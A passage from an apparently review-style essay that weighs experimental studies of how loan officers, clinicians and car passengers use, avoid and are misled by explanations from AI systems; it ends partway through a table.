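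A loan officer has to judge whether the AI is right, and a counterfactual does not settle this. In Cau and Spano's experiment, it gave participants three more rows of data to compare with the eleven facts they already had about the applicant. But making the comparison may reveal a reason for doubt. If the AI refuses a woman with a steady income but would accept her if she were married, the officer has grounds to overrule it. A bar chart takes less effort to read, but it can look just as orderly when the recommendation is wrong. Counterfactuals could therefore feel harder to understand and still help people catch mistakes.

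It also matters that the explanations took different forms, mostly a sentence for applicants and a table for Cau and Spano's participants. Loan officers might find a sentence as easy to read as applicants do, but it would give them less to check.

Liking an explanation also doesn't mean understanding the decision better. The findings for applicants and for the people who decide may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Researchers measured what applicants prefer and how well deciders perform, but none of these studies gave both groups the same explanation and measured both.

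### Looking away from the reasons

Cau and Spano showed participants the explanation whether or not they wanted it. In a bank, a loan officer may have to open the explanation herself and may prefer not to. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let people choose whether to see an explanation in a decision about real loans of $10,000 from a private US lender.

The study had 2,512 participants (Recruiting News Network, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*), who were recruited online to play loan officers. Each read about two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI system and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI's recommendation and favour the low-risk borrower, or treat the two equally. The loans were real, but each participant had only a small chance of deciding who got one. A decision took effect only if a random draw selected it, according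 to the study plan that Chan (2025) registered as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*.

Half the participants were due a fixed bonus, and the other half a bonus that depended on whether the borrower repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, gives the amounts as $0.50 and $1.00. The second group therefore had a small financial stake in repayment, as a lender does.

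Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. A larger payment for repaid loans made participants more likely to look at the ratings but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

Chan attributes this to willful ignorance. Some explanations revealed that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender against them. Participants who didn't look at the explanation could follow the AI with a clearer conscience, because they didn't have to knowingly choose between fairness and their bonus.

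People with the repayment bonus seem to have avoided what they might learn about discrimination, not explanations in general. For some participants, Chan's experiment replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an irrelevant detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. If people with the bonus skipped the explanation only because they wanted the loan repaid and thought the risk rating was enough, they should still have skipped it more often than the other group. Instead, the gap almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan described the explanations as purely financial.

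But willful ignorance explains only part of the avoidance. Altiorem also reports the 8.8-point increase as 19.5%, which implies that about 45% of people with the fixed bonus skipped the explanation, compared with about 54% of people with the repayment bonus. The people with the fixed bonus had no financial reason to skip it. Some may have wanted to save effort, and others may have expected not to understand it. (These percentages imply that slightly more people read the explanation than the 45% reported overall, perhaps because the two sets of figures cover different conditions.)

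Participants who saw that race and gender had raised the risk rating were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally, a relative increase of 40.6%, from about 18% to 26%. Roughly three-quarters still did not choose equal treatment, so transparency alone would have corrected only a small part of the bias.

Avoiding information about bias also did not protect people from blame. Chan let participants pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had put repayment first and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher if that person had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a role.

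The repayment bonus, which Altiorem describes as raising the stakes, let the decider earn up to 50 cents more and gave her a reason to side with the lender. The stakes for borrowers were the same in both groups. The experiment is therefore better evidence about conflicts of interest than about the seriousness of a decision. A loan officer could face a similar conflict if her pay depends on how many of her loans are repaid.

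### Paying less for a more useful explanation

In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Participants earned money for correctly predicting whether an actual past borrower had repaid a loan, and they could buy an explanation of the AI's rating. Chan asked them to name the most they would pay for it. A random draw then set the price, and they bought the explanation only if the price was no higher than their offer, so they could not gain by misstating what it was worth to them.

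The AI had rated one borrower a high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. The explanation would show whether the gap was the reason. After making a first offer for the explanation, participants learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, but their offers fell by 25.6%.

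A hypothetical example shows why the offers should have risen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the gap caused the high rating. Before learning about the certificate, a participant assumes that the borrower probably lost a job, and expects only a 30% chance of repayment whether or not the gap caused the rating. She will predict default whatever the explanation reveals, and will be right 70% of the time, so the explanation is worth nothing to her.

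Once she knows about the certificate, the cause of the high rating matters. If the gap caused it, the AI has treated a harmless fact as a warning, and the chance of repayment may be 80%. If something else caused it, the chance is still 30%.

| What she knows | Her best prediction | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate, no explanation | Repayment | 55% |
| Certificate, and the gap caused the rating | Repayment | 80% |
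| Certificate, and something else caused the rating | Default | 70% |

The explanation raises her accuracy from 55% (the average of 80% and 30%) to 75% (the average of 80% and 70%). If a right answer earns $1, the explanation is now worth 20 cents.

To see this, she has to imagine each thing the explanation might reveal and what she would do in each case. Chan calls the mistake a failure of contingent reasoning. Participants may have felt that they now knew all about the gap. But they had learned what it meant for the borrower without learning how it had affected the AI's output. When Chan guided participants through the reasoning, their offers rose by 23.7%, so they could follow the logic once someone laid it out.

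This mistake could matter more in a bank than avoiding uncomfortable facts, because people can make it without a conflict of interest. A loan officer often learns things about a borrower that are not in the file, and the AI's reasons would help her most in those cases. If she reasons like Chan's participants, she will be least interested in the explanation in those same cases.

### Evidence from working credit staff

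None of these experiments involved professional loan officers, who might do better. Experienced officers have a lower intrinsic load and may be better at judging when an AI's reasons are worth checking. They may also have habits and targets that online recruits lack.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) examines loan officers at a company that lends to small businesses. The officers received recommendations from an AI model and made the final decisions. The researchers measured how much profit the officers added beyond what the AI's recommendations alone would have earned. Officers added more when they collected and used "soft" information, which is knowledge about a borrower that does not fit easily into a data file. They added less when their interests differed from the company's, when they were averse to algorithms, or when they were mentally tired.

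These findings are about recommendations, not explanations, but they suggest that both of Chan's experiments concern real problems. Soft information made the explanation more valuable in the employment-gap example, and conflicting interests led participants to look away. The effect of fatigue is also a reason to doubt that officers will put up with explanations that take much effort, even ones that help them catch mistakes.

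When the company judged officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved, soft information became more valuable and conflicting interests did less harm, but aversion to algorithms and fatigue did more harm. An incentive that makes officers more careful may therefore also make them more tired or stubborn.

Credit staff may also decide what applicants read. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) draws on several years of field research in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and reports that employees rarely pass on AI outputs unchanged to customers, managers or colleagues. Singh and colleagues' participants had a similar task when they chose what to tell Evan. If a loan officer writes to the applicant in her own words, the quality of her explanation depends on whether she opened and understood the AI's.

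## Medicine: what clinicians prefer, what it costs them and what they do

Medical researchers have mostly tested explanations on working clinicians, whereas the loan experiments used online recruits playing loan officers. Clinicians' mistakes can kill, but the patients in these studies were invented or came from old records, so a wrong answer harmed nobody. Most of the studies had between 10 and 40 participants. They provide some evidence of how specialists read explanations on serious subjects, but very little on whether the seriousness itself matters, because hardly any of them varied the stakes.

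### The same reasons in four layouts

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the layout of a chatbot's reasons matters to doctors. With the chatbot's help, 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung lesions that are hard to tell apart, such as early cancer and tuberculosis. The doctor read each patient's file for up to 90 seconds, saw the chatbot's diagnosis and reasons, and then chose one of three diagnoses. The reasons appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or a text with the key evidence highlighted. The chatbot was reliable for half of the patients and wrong more often for the other half. After every five patients, the doctors filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire and rated their trust in the chatbot.

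| Layout | Reported load | Seconds per patient, reliable chatbot | Seconds per patient, less reliable chatbot | Trust (out of 5) | Doctors who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.87 | 79 | 107 | 4.05 | 5 |
| Table | 7.34 | 85 | 91 | 3.02 | 3 |
| Highlighted text | 7.92 | 87 | 96 | 4.17 | 8 |
| Flowchart | 8.35 | 99 | 113 | 3.53 | 2 |

The load scores are evidently not on the usual 0 to 100 scale, but the decision tree and the flowchart differ by about one standard deviation, which is large. The layouts presented the same kind of evidence, so most of this difference is probably extraneous load. Chu and colleagues suggest that the flowchart had too many boxes and paths to follow.

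The doctors trusted and preferred highlighted text most. Ease alone does not explain this, because only the flowchart was more tiring. Doctors who chose highlighted text said that they knew the format from other chatbots and that it kept the whole clinical picture in view. Chu and colleagues had predicted that it would earn the least trust.

Layout had no detectable effect on accuracy, but the doctors made so few mistakes that the experiment could hardly have detected one. The published averages imply 6 mistakes with the decision tree, 7 with the table, 8 with highlighted text and 10 with the flowchart, out of 220 diagnoses each. Even with the less reliable chatbot, the doctors were right 95.5% of the time, so they apparently recognised most of its errors, which left little overreliance for any explanation to prevent.

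Doctors decided fastest with the tree when the chatbot was reliable, but they took 28 seconds longer with it when the chatbot was less reliable, compared with only 6 seconds longer with the table. A doctor who suspects a mistake may have to work back through the branches to find where the reasoning went wrong. If so, doctors can accept a decision tree quickly but need longer to check it, and a hospital that timed them only on easy cases would overrate this layout. The doctors did not report a heavier load with the less reliable chatbot, even though they spent an average of 14 seconds longer per patient.

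### More detail in four steps

Like layout, the amount of information is a source of load. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) increased it step by step in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They recruited 28 US clinicians who work with breast cancer, about 60% of them radiologists, and asked them to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then used four versions of an AI system that was right about 81% of the time. They judged ten images with each version and then answered two questions from the NASA-TLX, on mental demand and stress.

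| What the clinicians saw | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's diagnosis | 1.71 | 1.07 |
| The same, with a probability for each diagnosis | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| The same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked | 1.61 | 1.29 |

Mental demand did not change significantly at any step. Stress rose significantly only when the system began to mark the tumour, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 11 of the 28 clinicians each answering one point higher. All the averages were near the bottom of the scale.

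Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the rise in stress to the effort of interpreting a new kind of information. But stress fell again at the last step, which kept the marked tumour and added more detail, so the amount of detail cannot be the whole cause. Everyone saw the four versions in the same order, so practice could have hidden a rise in mental demand, and a hard set of images at the third step could have caused the rise in stress. One result at *p* = 0.015 is also weak evidence in an analysis with six comparisons.

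The clinicians in this study had to take in only a few percentages and an outline on an image. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, reports studies in which explanations increased cognitive load and slowed people down, particularly when several kinds appeared at once. The breast-cancer result therefore doesn't show that clinicians can absorb any amount of explanation without extra effort.

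### Bar charts first

Clinicians asked to choose between explanation styles usually prefer feature-based ones. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* with ten clinicians in Pavia, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. The clinicians read the records of real Covid-19 patients and an AI system's prediction of whether each patient needed to be in hospital. For each patient, they saw a SHAP bar chart, a decision tree and a Bayesian network, a diagram of how factors change one another's probabilities.

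The infectious-disease specialists chose the bar chart for 72% of patients. The emergency clinicians were more divided, choosing the bar chart for 44% and the tree for 36%. One of them, who talked through his decisions, liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. He and a colleague from infectious diseases each spent about 17 seconds on a bar chart and more than 30 on a tree.

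Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared a feature-based explanation with a counterfactual and an if–then rule. Their 39 nurses and physicians read five invented cases in which an AI system had warned that the patient might die or need intensive care within a day. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants rated their understanding of the feature-based explanations at 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the counterfactuals and 0.66 for the rules. Feature-based explanations also raised their trust in the AI the most. These differences are statistically significant but only about a fifth of one step on the scale.

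Brown and colleagues also tried to measure influence without ratings. Participants listed the five measurements that worried them most about a patient and could revise the list after each explanation. They made 0.81 changes on average after a feature-based explanation, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. This test favours feature-based explanations because they present scored measurements, much like the list participants had to write. They also included more measurements, 5.6 on average compared with 3.8 for each of the other two styles. Since the lists had no right answer, more changes did not necessarily mean better judgement.

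For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart specialists, including two nurses, about a system that warns of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked the SHAP bar chart first. Ten ranked if–then rules last, often because a cardiologist would already know what was in them.

Some interviewees liked the counterfactuals because they suggested what to do, but such suggestions can be misleading in medicine. For example, a counterfactual might show that the AI would give a patient a lower risk estimate if her level of NT-proBNP were lower. This substance enters the blood when the heart is under strain, so a high level is a sign of the problem, not its cause. Changing the blood reading would not cure heart failure, whereas a loan applicant who raises her income does become a better risk. Haas and colleagues therefore labelled their counterfactuals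 as hypothetical scenarios, not treatment advice.

This difference may help explain why clinicians rate counterfactuals lower than refused loan applicants do. Like loan officers, clinicians have to judge whether the AI is right, and a bar chart lets them quickly see whether the AI picked up the same signs they did. Ten of the 15 interviewees said the bar chart matched their own clinical reasoning. One said NT-proBNP was what they "would have guessed at first glance". But an AI system can pick out the expected signs and still reach the wrong conclusion, so this agreement is reassuring but only a weak check on whether the AI is right.

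Clinicians also want short explanations. In Brown and colleagues' study, 77% preferred a feature-based explanation with only the most important measurements to one that listed them all, and 84% preferred a short rule. Lay participants in the survey of six decisions liked complete explanations best, but those contained about eight factors, whereas the clinicians' AI system used 55, each measured repeatedly. The difference between the two results may be due more to the length of the list than to the reader's expertise.

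Nearly half of Brown and colleagues' participants (46%) nevertheless wanted to see several styles of explanation together. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), a survey of 14 clinicians about maternal health in Bangladesh, participants favoured a combined explanation in 30 of 42 answers. Unusually, the survey covered a low-risk, a medium-risk and a high-risk patient, but with 14 answers for each patient, it could have detected only a very large difference in preference between risk levels.

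### Seniority and the need for an explanation

Clinicians may prefer one explanation to another without needing either. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a system that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. Six said the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient's condition and the decision were. One nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when a system assigns a bed than when it distinguishes pneumonia from a chronic lung disease that looks similar.

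Simple decisions can have low or high stakes. Choosing a patient's bed, the simple decision here, is also the less serious one because a mistake can usually be corrected. When a patient's heart has stopped, the stakes are high, but the decision is still simple if everyone in the room knows what to do. The interviewees' answers suggest that an explanation would add little in such a case.

Rahman and colleagues also conclude that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff, and that the need fades as people get used to a system. Both claims are plausible, but the interviews support them only weakly. Only two of the 14 participants linked the need for explanations to experience, and one of them was a senior nurse speaking about juniors. None of the participants had used an AI-based warning system at work, so they were predicting how they would feel once they got used to one.

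Other research gives the first claim some support. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep medicine, cites a 2023 experiment in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI, participants said the same explanation could slow experts down and still give trainees too little information. One participant solved this by sketching two versions.

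*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reviews evidence that novices often follow wrong advice, even when they call themselves sceptical, because they lack confidence in their own judgement. The junior clinicians who most want explanations may therefore also be the easiest to persuade with bad ones.

Experience does not reliably stop clinicians from accepting wrong AI predictions, though. Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that the AI was wrong on about half of them, and told the clinicians that some predictions were wrong. They still agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct one, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. Agreement tended to be higher among the more experienced clinicians.

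That figure probably overstates their overreliance. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, but for many of these patients either decision could have been reasonable. Bergomi and colleagues also had no comparison group that saw only the predictions, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often without the explanations.

### Doses and glances

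An early experiment compared AI recommendations with and without explanations to find out what the explanations add. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by setting doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's recommended doses, or the recommended doses with a simple feature-based explanation.

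The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour when it came alone and 85 when it came with an explanation. For the blood-pressure drug, the average shift was the same with or without an explanation. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice any more closely.

The explanation thus did not make the advice more persuasive, but it may still have been useful. It could have led doctors to follow good advice more and bad advice less without changing the average shift. Nagendran and colleagues could not check this because nobody knows the correct dose for such patients.

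In an eye-tracking study published a year later, Nagendran and colleagues addressed this problem by making some of the advice plainly unsafe. The 19 doctors fixated on the AI's screen 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each of the four explanations received 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that was not statistically significant.

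The numbers don't clearly show that explanations fail to protect doctors from bad advice, though people often have this result in mind when they say so. The rise from 75 to 94 is about a quarter, but the researchers acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to tell such a rise from chance. The doctors' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were close to the safe recommendations and far from the unsafe ones, so the doctors seem to have recognised the unsafe doses, perhaps without needing to read why the AI had suggested them.

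The doctors' ratings of the explanations were again a poor guide to their behaviour. They rated the explanation that showed similar patients from the AI's training data at only 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for explanations in general. Yet, relative to its size on the screen, they looked at it more often than any other explanation, about six times as often as expected by chance. They looked at the feature-based explanation about three times as often as expected by chance. The doctors may have kept looking at the similar patients because they found them puzzling, so neither measure alone shows which explanation helped.

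*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found the same gap between opinion and behaviour. Participants welcomed explanations of the AI's suggestions for nurses' shifts, but did not accept more of the suggestions or feel more confident. They looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. The clinical equivalent would be a radiologist who reads the AI's reasons when she should be looking at the X-ray.

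The confidence an AI system displays may affect clinicians more than the reasons it gives. In the breast-cancer experiment, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer when it gave its diagnosis a probability below 90%. This could be sensible caution, but images that an AI classifies with low confidence are probably hard for people too, so the clinicians might have hesitated even without seeing the number. Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high stated confidence led to overreliance. Their evidence is that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, while trust and agreement did not rise significantly.

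### Estimating the age of a fetus

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar. The participants estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head. At least a day later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate beside each image. After another break, they did it with both the estimate and a case-based explanation, which marked parts of the image and matched them with parts of images the AI had learned from. A match meant, in effect, that the fetus looked a particular age, such as 30 weeks.

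Sonographers normally calculate a fetus's age from measurements, so they had little practice at judging it by eye. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own, 15.7 days with the AI's estimate, and 14.3 days with the explanation. The first improvement is clear, but the second could easily be due to chance. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by copying it.

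The average improvement was 1.4 days, but results varied widely among the ten participants. Six became more accurate when they saw the explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, two of them by more than 4 days. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Some of this variation must be noise, since nobody gives exactly the same estimates twice. Nicolson and colleagues had no comparison group that repeated the task without explanations.

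In this study, unlike in the sepsis experiments, participants who found the explanations more helpful also improved more (*r* = −0.74 between rated helpfulness and the change in error). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants knew whether the explanations were helping them.

The explanations may have helped participants by persuading them to follow the AI. It was much more accurate than they were, so following it more often would usually reduce their error, whether or not they had understood anything. One participant agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

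Persuasion does not explain every participant's improvement, since another also improved by 7.1 days while agreeing with the AI on only 37% of images. But it would reconcile this study with the others. Helpfulness ratings may partly reflect how convincing an explanation was, and a convincing explanation improves decisions only when the AI is usually better than the person it convinces. To separate persuasion from real help, researchers would need to check whether people who rate an explanation highly are also better at spotting the AI's worst estimates. Across all ten participants, appropriate reliance on the AI rose only from 66% to 69% of images, which was not significant.

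*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports the same mix of benefit and danger with newer technology. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions using a language model that cited its sources, without knowing that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on it when they should not have, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at average accuracy.

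### Whether expertise lowers the load

Cognitive load theory implies that experts should find the same material easier than novices do, and the breast-cancer study partly supports this. Older clinicians reported less mental demand and stress than younger ones, and mental demand also varied with years of experience.

These results are far less certain than the published statistics suggest. The statistics for experience imply about 100 separate answers, but only 28 people took part, so the analysis seems to have treated each clinician's repeated answers as if they came from different people. The questions were also about the whole task of diagnosing an ultrasound image with AI, and an experienced radiologist may find the image easier to read without finding the explanation any easier.

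Clinicians with medical expertise do not necessarily know how to read AI explanations. The participants in the fetal-age study knew ultrasound well, but none had used heatmaps to analyse images before. Some found the explanations confusing, and one complained that the marked areas "often bore no relationship to the test image". Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar format added unnecessary mental effort, though they did not measure it. Several of the heart specialists needed SHAP values explained to them before they could understand the bar chart, which they went on to prefer.

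The evidence that expertise changes which format suits people is somewhat better. The emergency clinicians in Pavia were more open to decision trees than their colleagues in infectious diseases, and the more experienced clinicians there divided almost evenly between bar charts (48%) and trees (44%). In Brown and colleagues' study, physicians considered explanations more important after seeing them, while nurses did not change their minds. The researchers suggest that nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to alter.

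But these comparisons involve only a few people, and they concern work habits as much as depth of knowledge. An emergency doctor is no less expert than an infectious disease specialist. Most plausibly, expertise lowers the intrinsic load of the case, while the extraneous load of an explanation depends on whether its format resembles something the reader already uses. Even a familiar format may not feel easy, however. The general practitioners found highlighted text familiar and trusted it most, yet reported a heavier load with it than with a tree or a table. Researchers could test this by giving junior and senior doctors the same cases in the same formats, and asking separately how hard the case was and how hard the explanation was.

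Expertise shows more clearly in how people respond to wrong advice. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran experiments on diagnosing skin disease with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a fluent explanation from a language model made lay people more likely to trust the AI's diagnosis whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, the explanations improved their accuracy by about 13%. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among the physicians, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes the experienced physicians as more resilient to incorrect advice. Doctors can compare an explanation with what they see on the patient's skin, while lay people usually have only the explanation to go on. However, the lay participants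 were judging pictures, and a patient frightened by a mark on her own arm might respond to the same explanation quite differently.

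## Driving: passengers and drivers who may have to take over

In a car, the situation may change before an explanation ends, whereas a doctor or loan officer can usually read an explanation twice before deciding. A passenger may stand to lose only a few minutes at one point in a trip and her life at another, because danger in traffic rises and falls within seconds. The stakes are steadier for a loan applicant, since the size of the loan doesn't change while she reads the bank's letter.

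"Braking because a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes about three seconds to say at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute. The complete explanation of the refused loan in the survey of six decisions would take about 25 seconds, and the counterfactual about 8. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that experimenters commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control of a car. That is slightly too little time to read out the counterfactual, and a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers more than 230 metres in it.

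The purpose of an explanation depends on who is responsible for the driving. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 3 car drives itself under some conditions and lets the driver look away, but the driver has to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car does all the driving within a certain area or set of conditions, so the person inside is a passenger. Passengers need only understand what the car is doing and feel safe enough to ride in it. Drivers of Level 3 cars may have to act on an explanation, and a misleading one could make them take the wheel at the wrong moment.

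Most researchers study both groups with online videos or driving simulators, partly because they cannot safely give people false explanations on a public road.

### When passengers want to hear from the car

Early studies mostly tested whether explanations made people trust self-driving cars, and focused less on when people needed an explanation. To study this, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, showed 18 people, mostly students, 38 short dashcam videos. Participants were asked to imagine being passengers in a self-driving car and to rate how necessary an explanation was from 1 to 10. Average ratings for each video ranged from 2.27 to 8.22.

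The study's best-known conclusion is that people agree that they want an explanation for near-crashes but disagree about ordinary driving. The evidence for the agreement is a comparison of two of the 38 videos. Ratings varied least for a sudden brake (a standard deviation of 2.11) and most for a car that gradually sped up (3.41). That difference could have many causes, including that ratings near the top of a scale have less room to vary. Near-crashes had a higher correlation with the need for an explanation than any other type of scene, but it was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites the study as finding that people primarily seek explanations at critical moments.

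Shen and colleagues also had participants rank four wordings for each video. The wordings gave either the car's action alone or the action and the reason for it, in the first or third person ("I'll slow down" or "The car is about to slow down"). Participants showed a significant preference in 16 of the 38 videos, but the researchers found nothing that those 16 had in common. The study had 18 participants, so the researchers could easily have missed a link between the situation and the preferred wording.

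A later experiment tested what happens when a car delays its message or says nothing. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the passenger seat of a virtual-reality simulator. Each participant experienced six kinds of event with two voice assistants. One announced every event immediately. The other, selective assistant spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, following a fixed plan that took account of how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, first for the assistant that always spoke and then for the selective one.

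| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective assistant | Appropriate | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 → 4.46 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 → 4.61 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate | 6.05 → 6.07 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | 20 seconds later | 4.17 → 5.20 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
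| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | 20 seconds later | 4.05 → 5.00 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 → 5.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Passengers found the delayed messages more appropriate and not significantly less useful. News of a later arrival, which resembles the navigation-app scenario in the survey of six decisions, can wait for a break in what the passenger is doing. Across all six events, passengers also rated the selective assistant as less interrupting than the other assistant (2.14 against 3.71). Smaller differences may be unreliable, because passengers rated the emergency-vehicle message about half a point more interrupting when it came from the selective assistant, even though both assistants gave the same message at the same moment.

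When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, passengers did not find silence more appropriate than an announcement, even though they were watching the road and could see her. Some wanted to know that the car had detected her too. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Passengers' pupils also widened more when the assistant said nothing. This may have been alarm, but they may also have been working out for themselves whether the car had detected her. If so, leaving out an explanation does not always reduce cognitive load.

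Average trust was almost identical for the two assistants (4.95 and 4.96), but participants differed in which one they preferred. The more they had trusted self-driving cars beforehand, the more they favoured the selective assistant, with a correlation of 0.79 for appropriateness. Those who most needed reassurance tended to prefer the assistant that always spoke.

A car could also let passengers ask for explanations when they want them. Molaei (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, first collected questions that potential passengers might ask and found that existing explanation methods do not readily answer many of them. In a second study, participants who received interactive text answers understood the car's decisions better than those who only watched it drive. This comparison does not show whether asking works better than hearing the same information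 unprompted.

### Wrong explanations from a car that drives well

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge a car that drives properly but gives wrong explanations. In the study, 232 people watched online videos of a simulated self-driving car in situations ranging from reversing in a car park to stopping for a pedestrian who jumped into the road. Participants were 24 years old on average, and about three-quarters were women. Each watched nine scenes three times, in random order. Only the explanation changed between viewings of the same scene. It appeared on the dashboard and was spoken by a synthetic voice.

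After each video, participants rated their comfort, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving from 0 to 10. They also chose whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control themselves.

| Explanation | Example, as the car brakes for a pedestrian | Comfort | Would rely on the car | Satisfaction | Confidence in the driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
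| Accurate | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | 4.59 | 37% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 3.48 | 24% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 2.71 | 16% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

Confidence in the driving fell from 5.16 to 3.68 to 2.84, although the driving had not changed. This surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but participants may have had good reason to lose confidence. If the explanation reports what the car has detected, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might misjudge how she will move, and may only have been lucky this time. That reasoning fails if a separate program writes the explanations and the driving software recognised her correctly. Participants could not tell which was true. Kaufman and colleagues suggest showing passengers separate indicators for the two systems,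 but warn that this could mislead people if the systems are connected.

The design probably made the effect larger than it would be on an ordinary trip. Participants saw each scene with both right and wrong explanations, so the errors were hard to miss. They later rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important than the car's driving ability in their decision to rely on it. The researchers attribute this partly to the experiment's focus on errors. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars was about the same after the experiment as before, so the errors seem to have damaged their view of the particular car but not of the technology.

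In the videos where the car misdescribed its action, satisfaction and confidence were each almost half a point lower when the announced action would have caused a crash than when it would have led only to a wrong turn. But the researchers compared different scenes, and those in which a wrong manoeuvre would cause a crash may also be more frightening in other ways.

Kaufman and colleagues conclude that carmakers should deploy accurate explanations or potentially none at all. Their experiment had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether inaccurate explanations are worse than none.

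Carmakers could instead hide small mistakes by using vaguer words. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A transparency paradox?* with 39 passengers in a virtual-reality simulator at the University of Oxford. On one ride, the car called every traffic light a "traffic sign" and every cycle, motorbike or car a "vehicle", so passengers could not tell whether it had mistaken one for another. On the other two, it used specific names for what it detected, which were rarely wrong on one ride and often wrong on the other. The car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on all three rides. Passengers gave ratings from 1 to 7 after each ride and pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

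| Explanations | Visible errors | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
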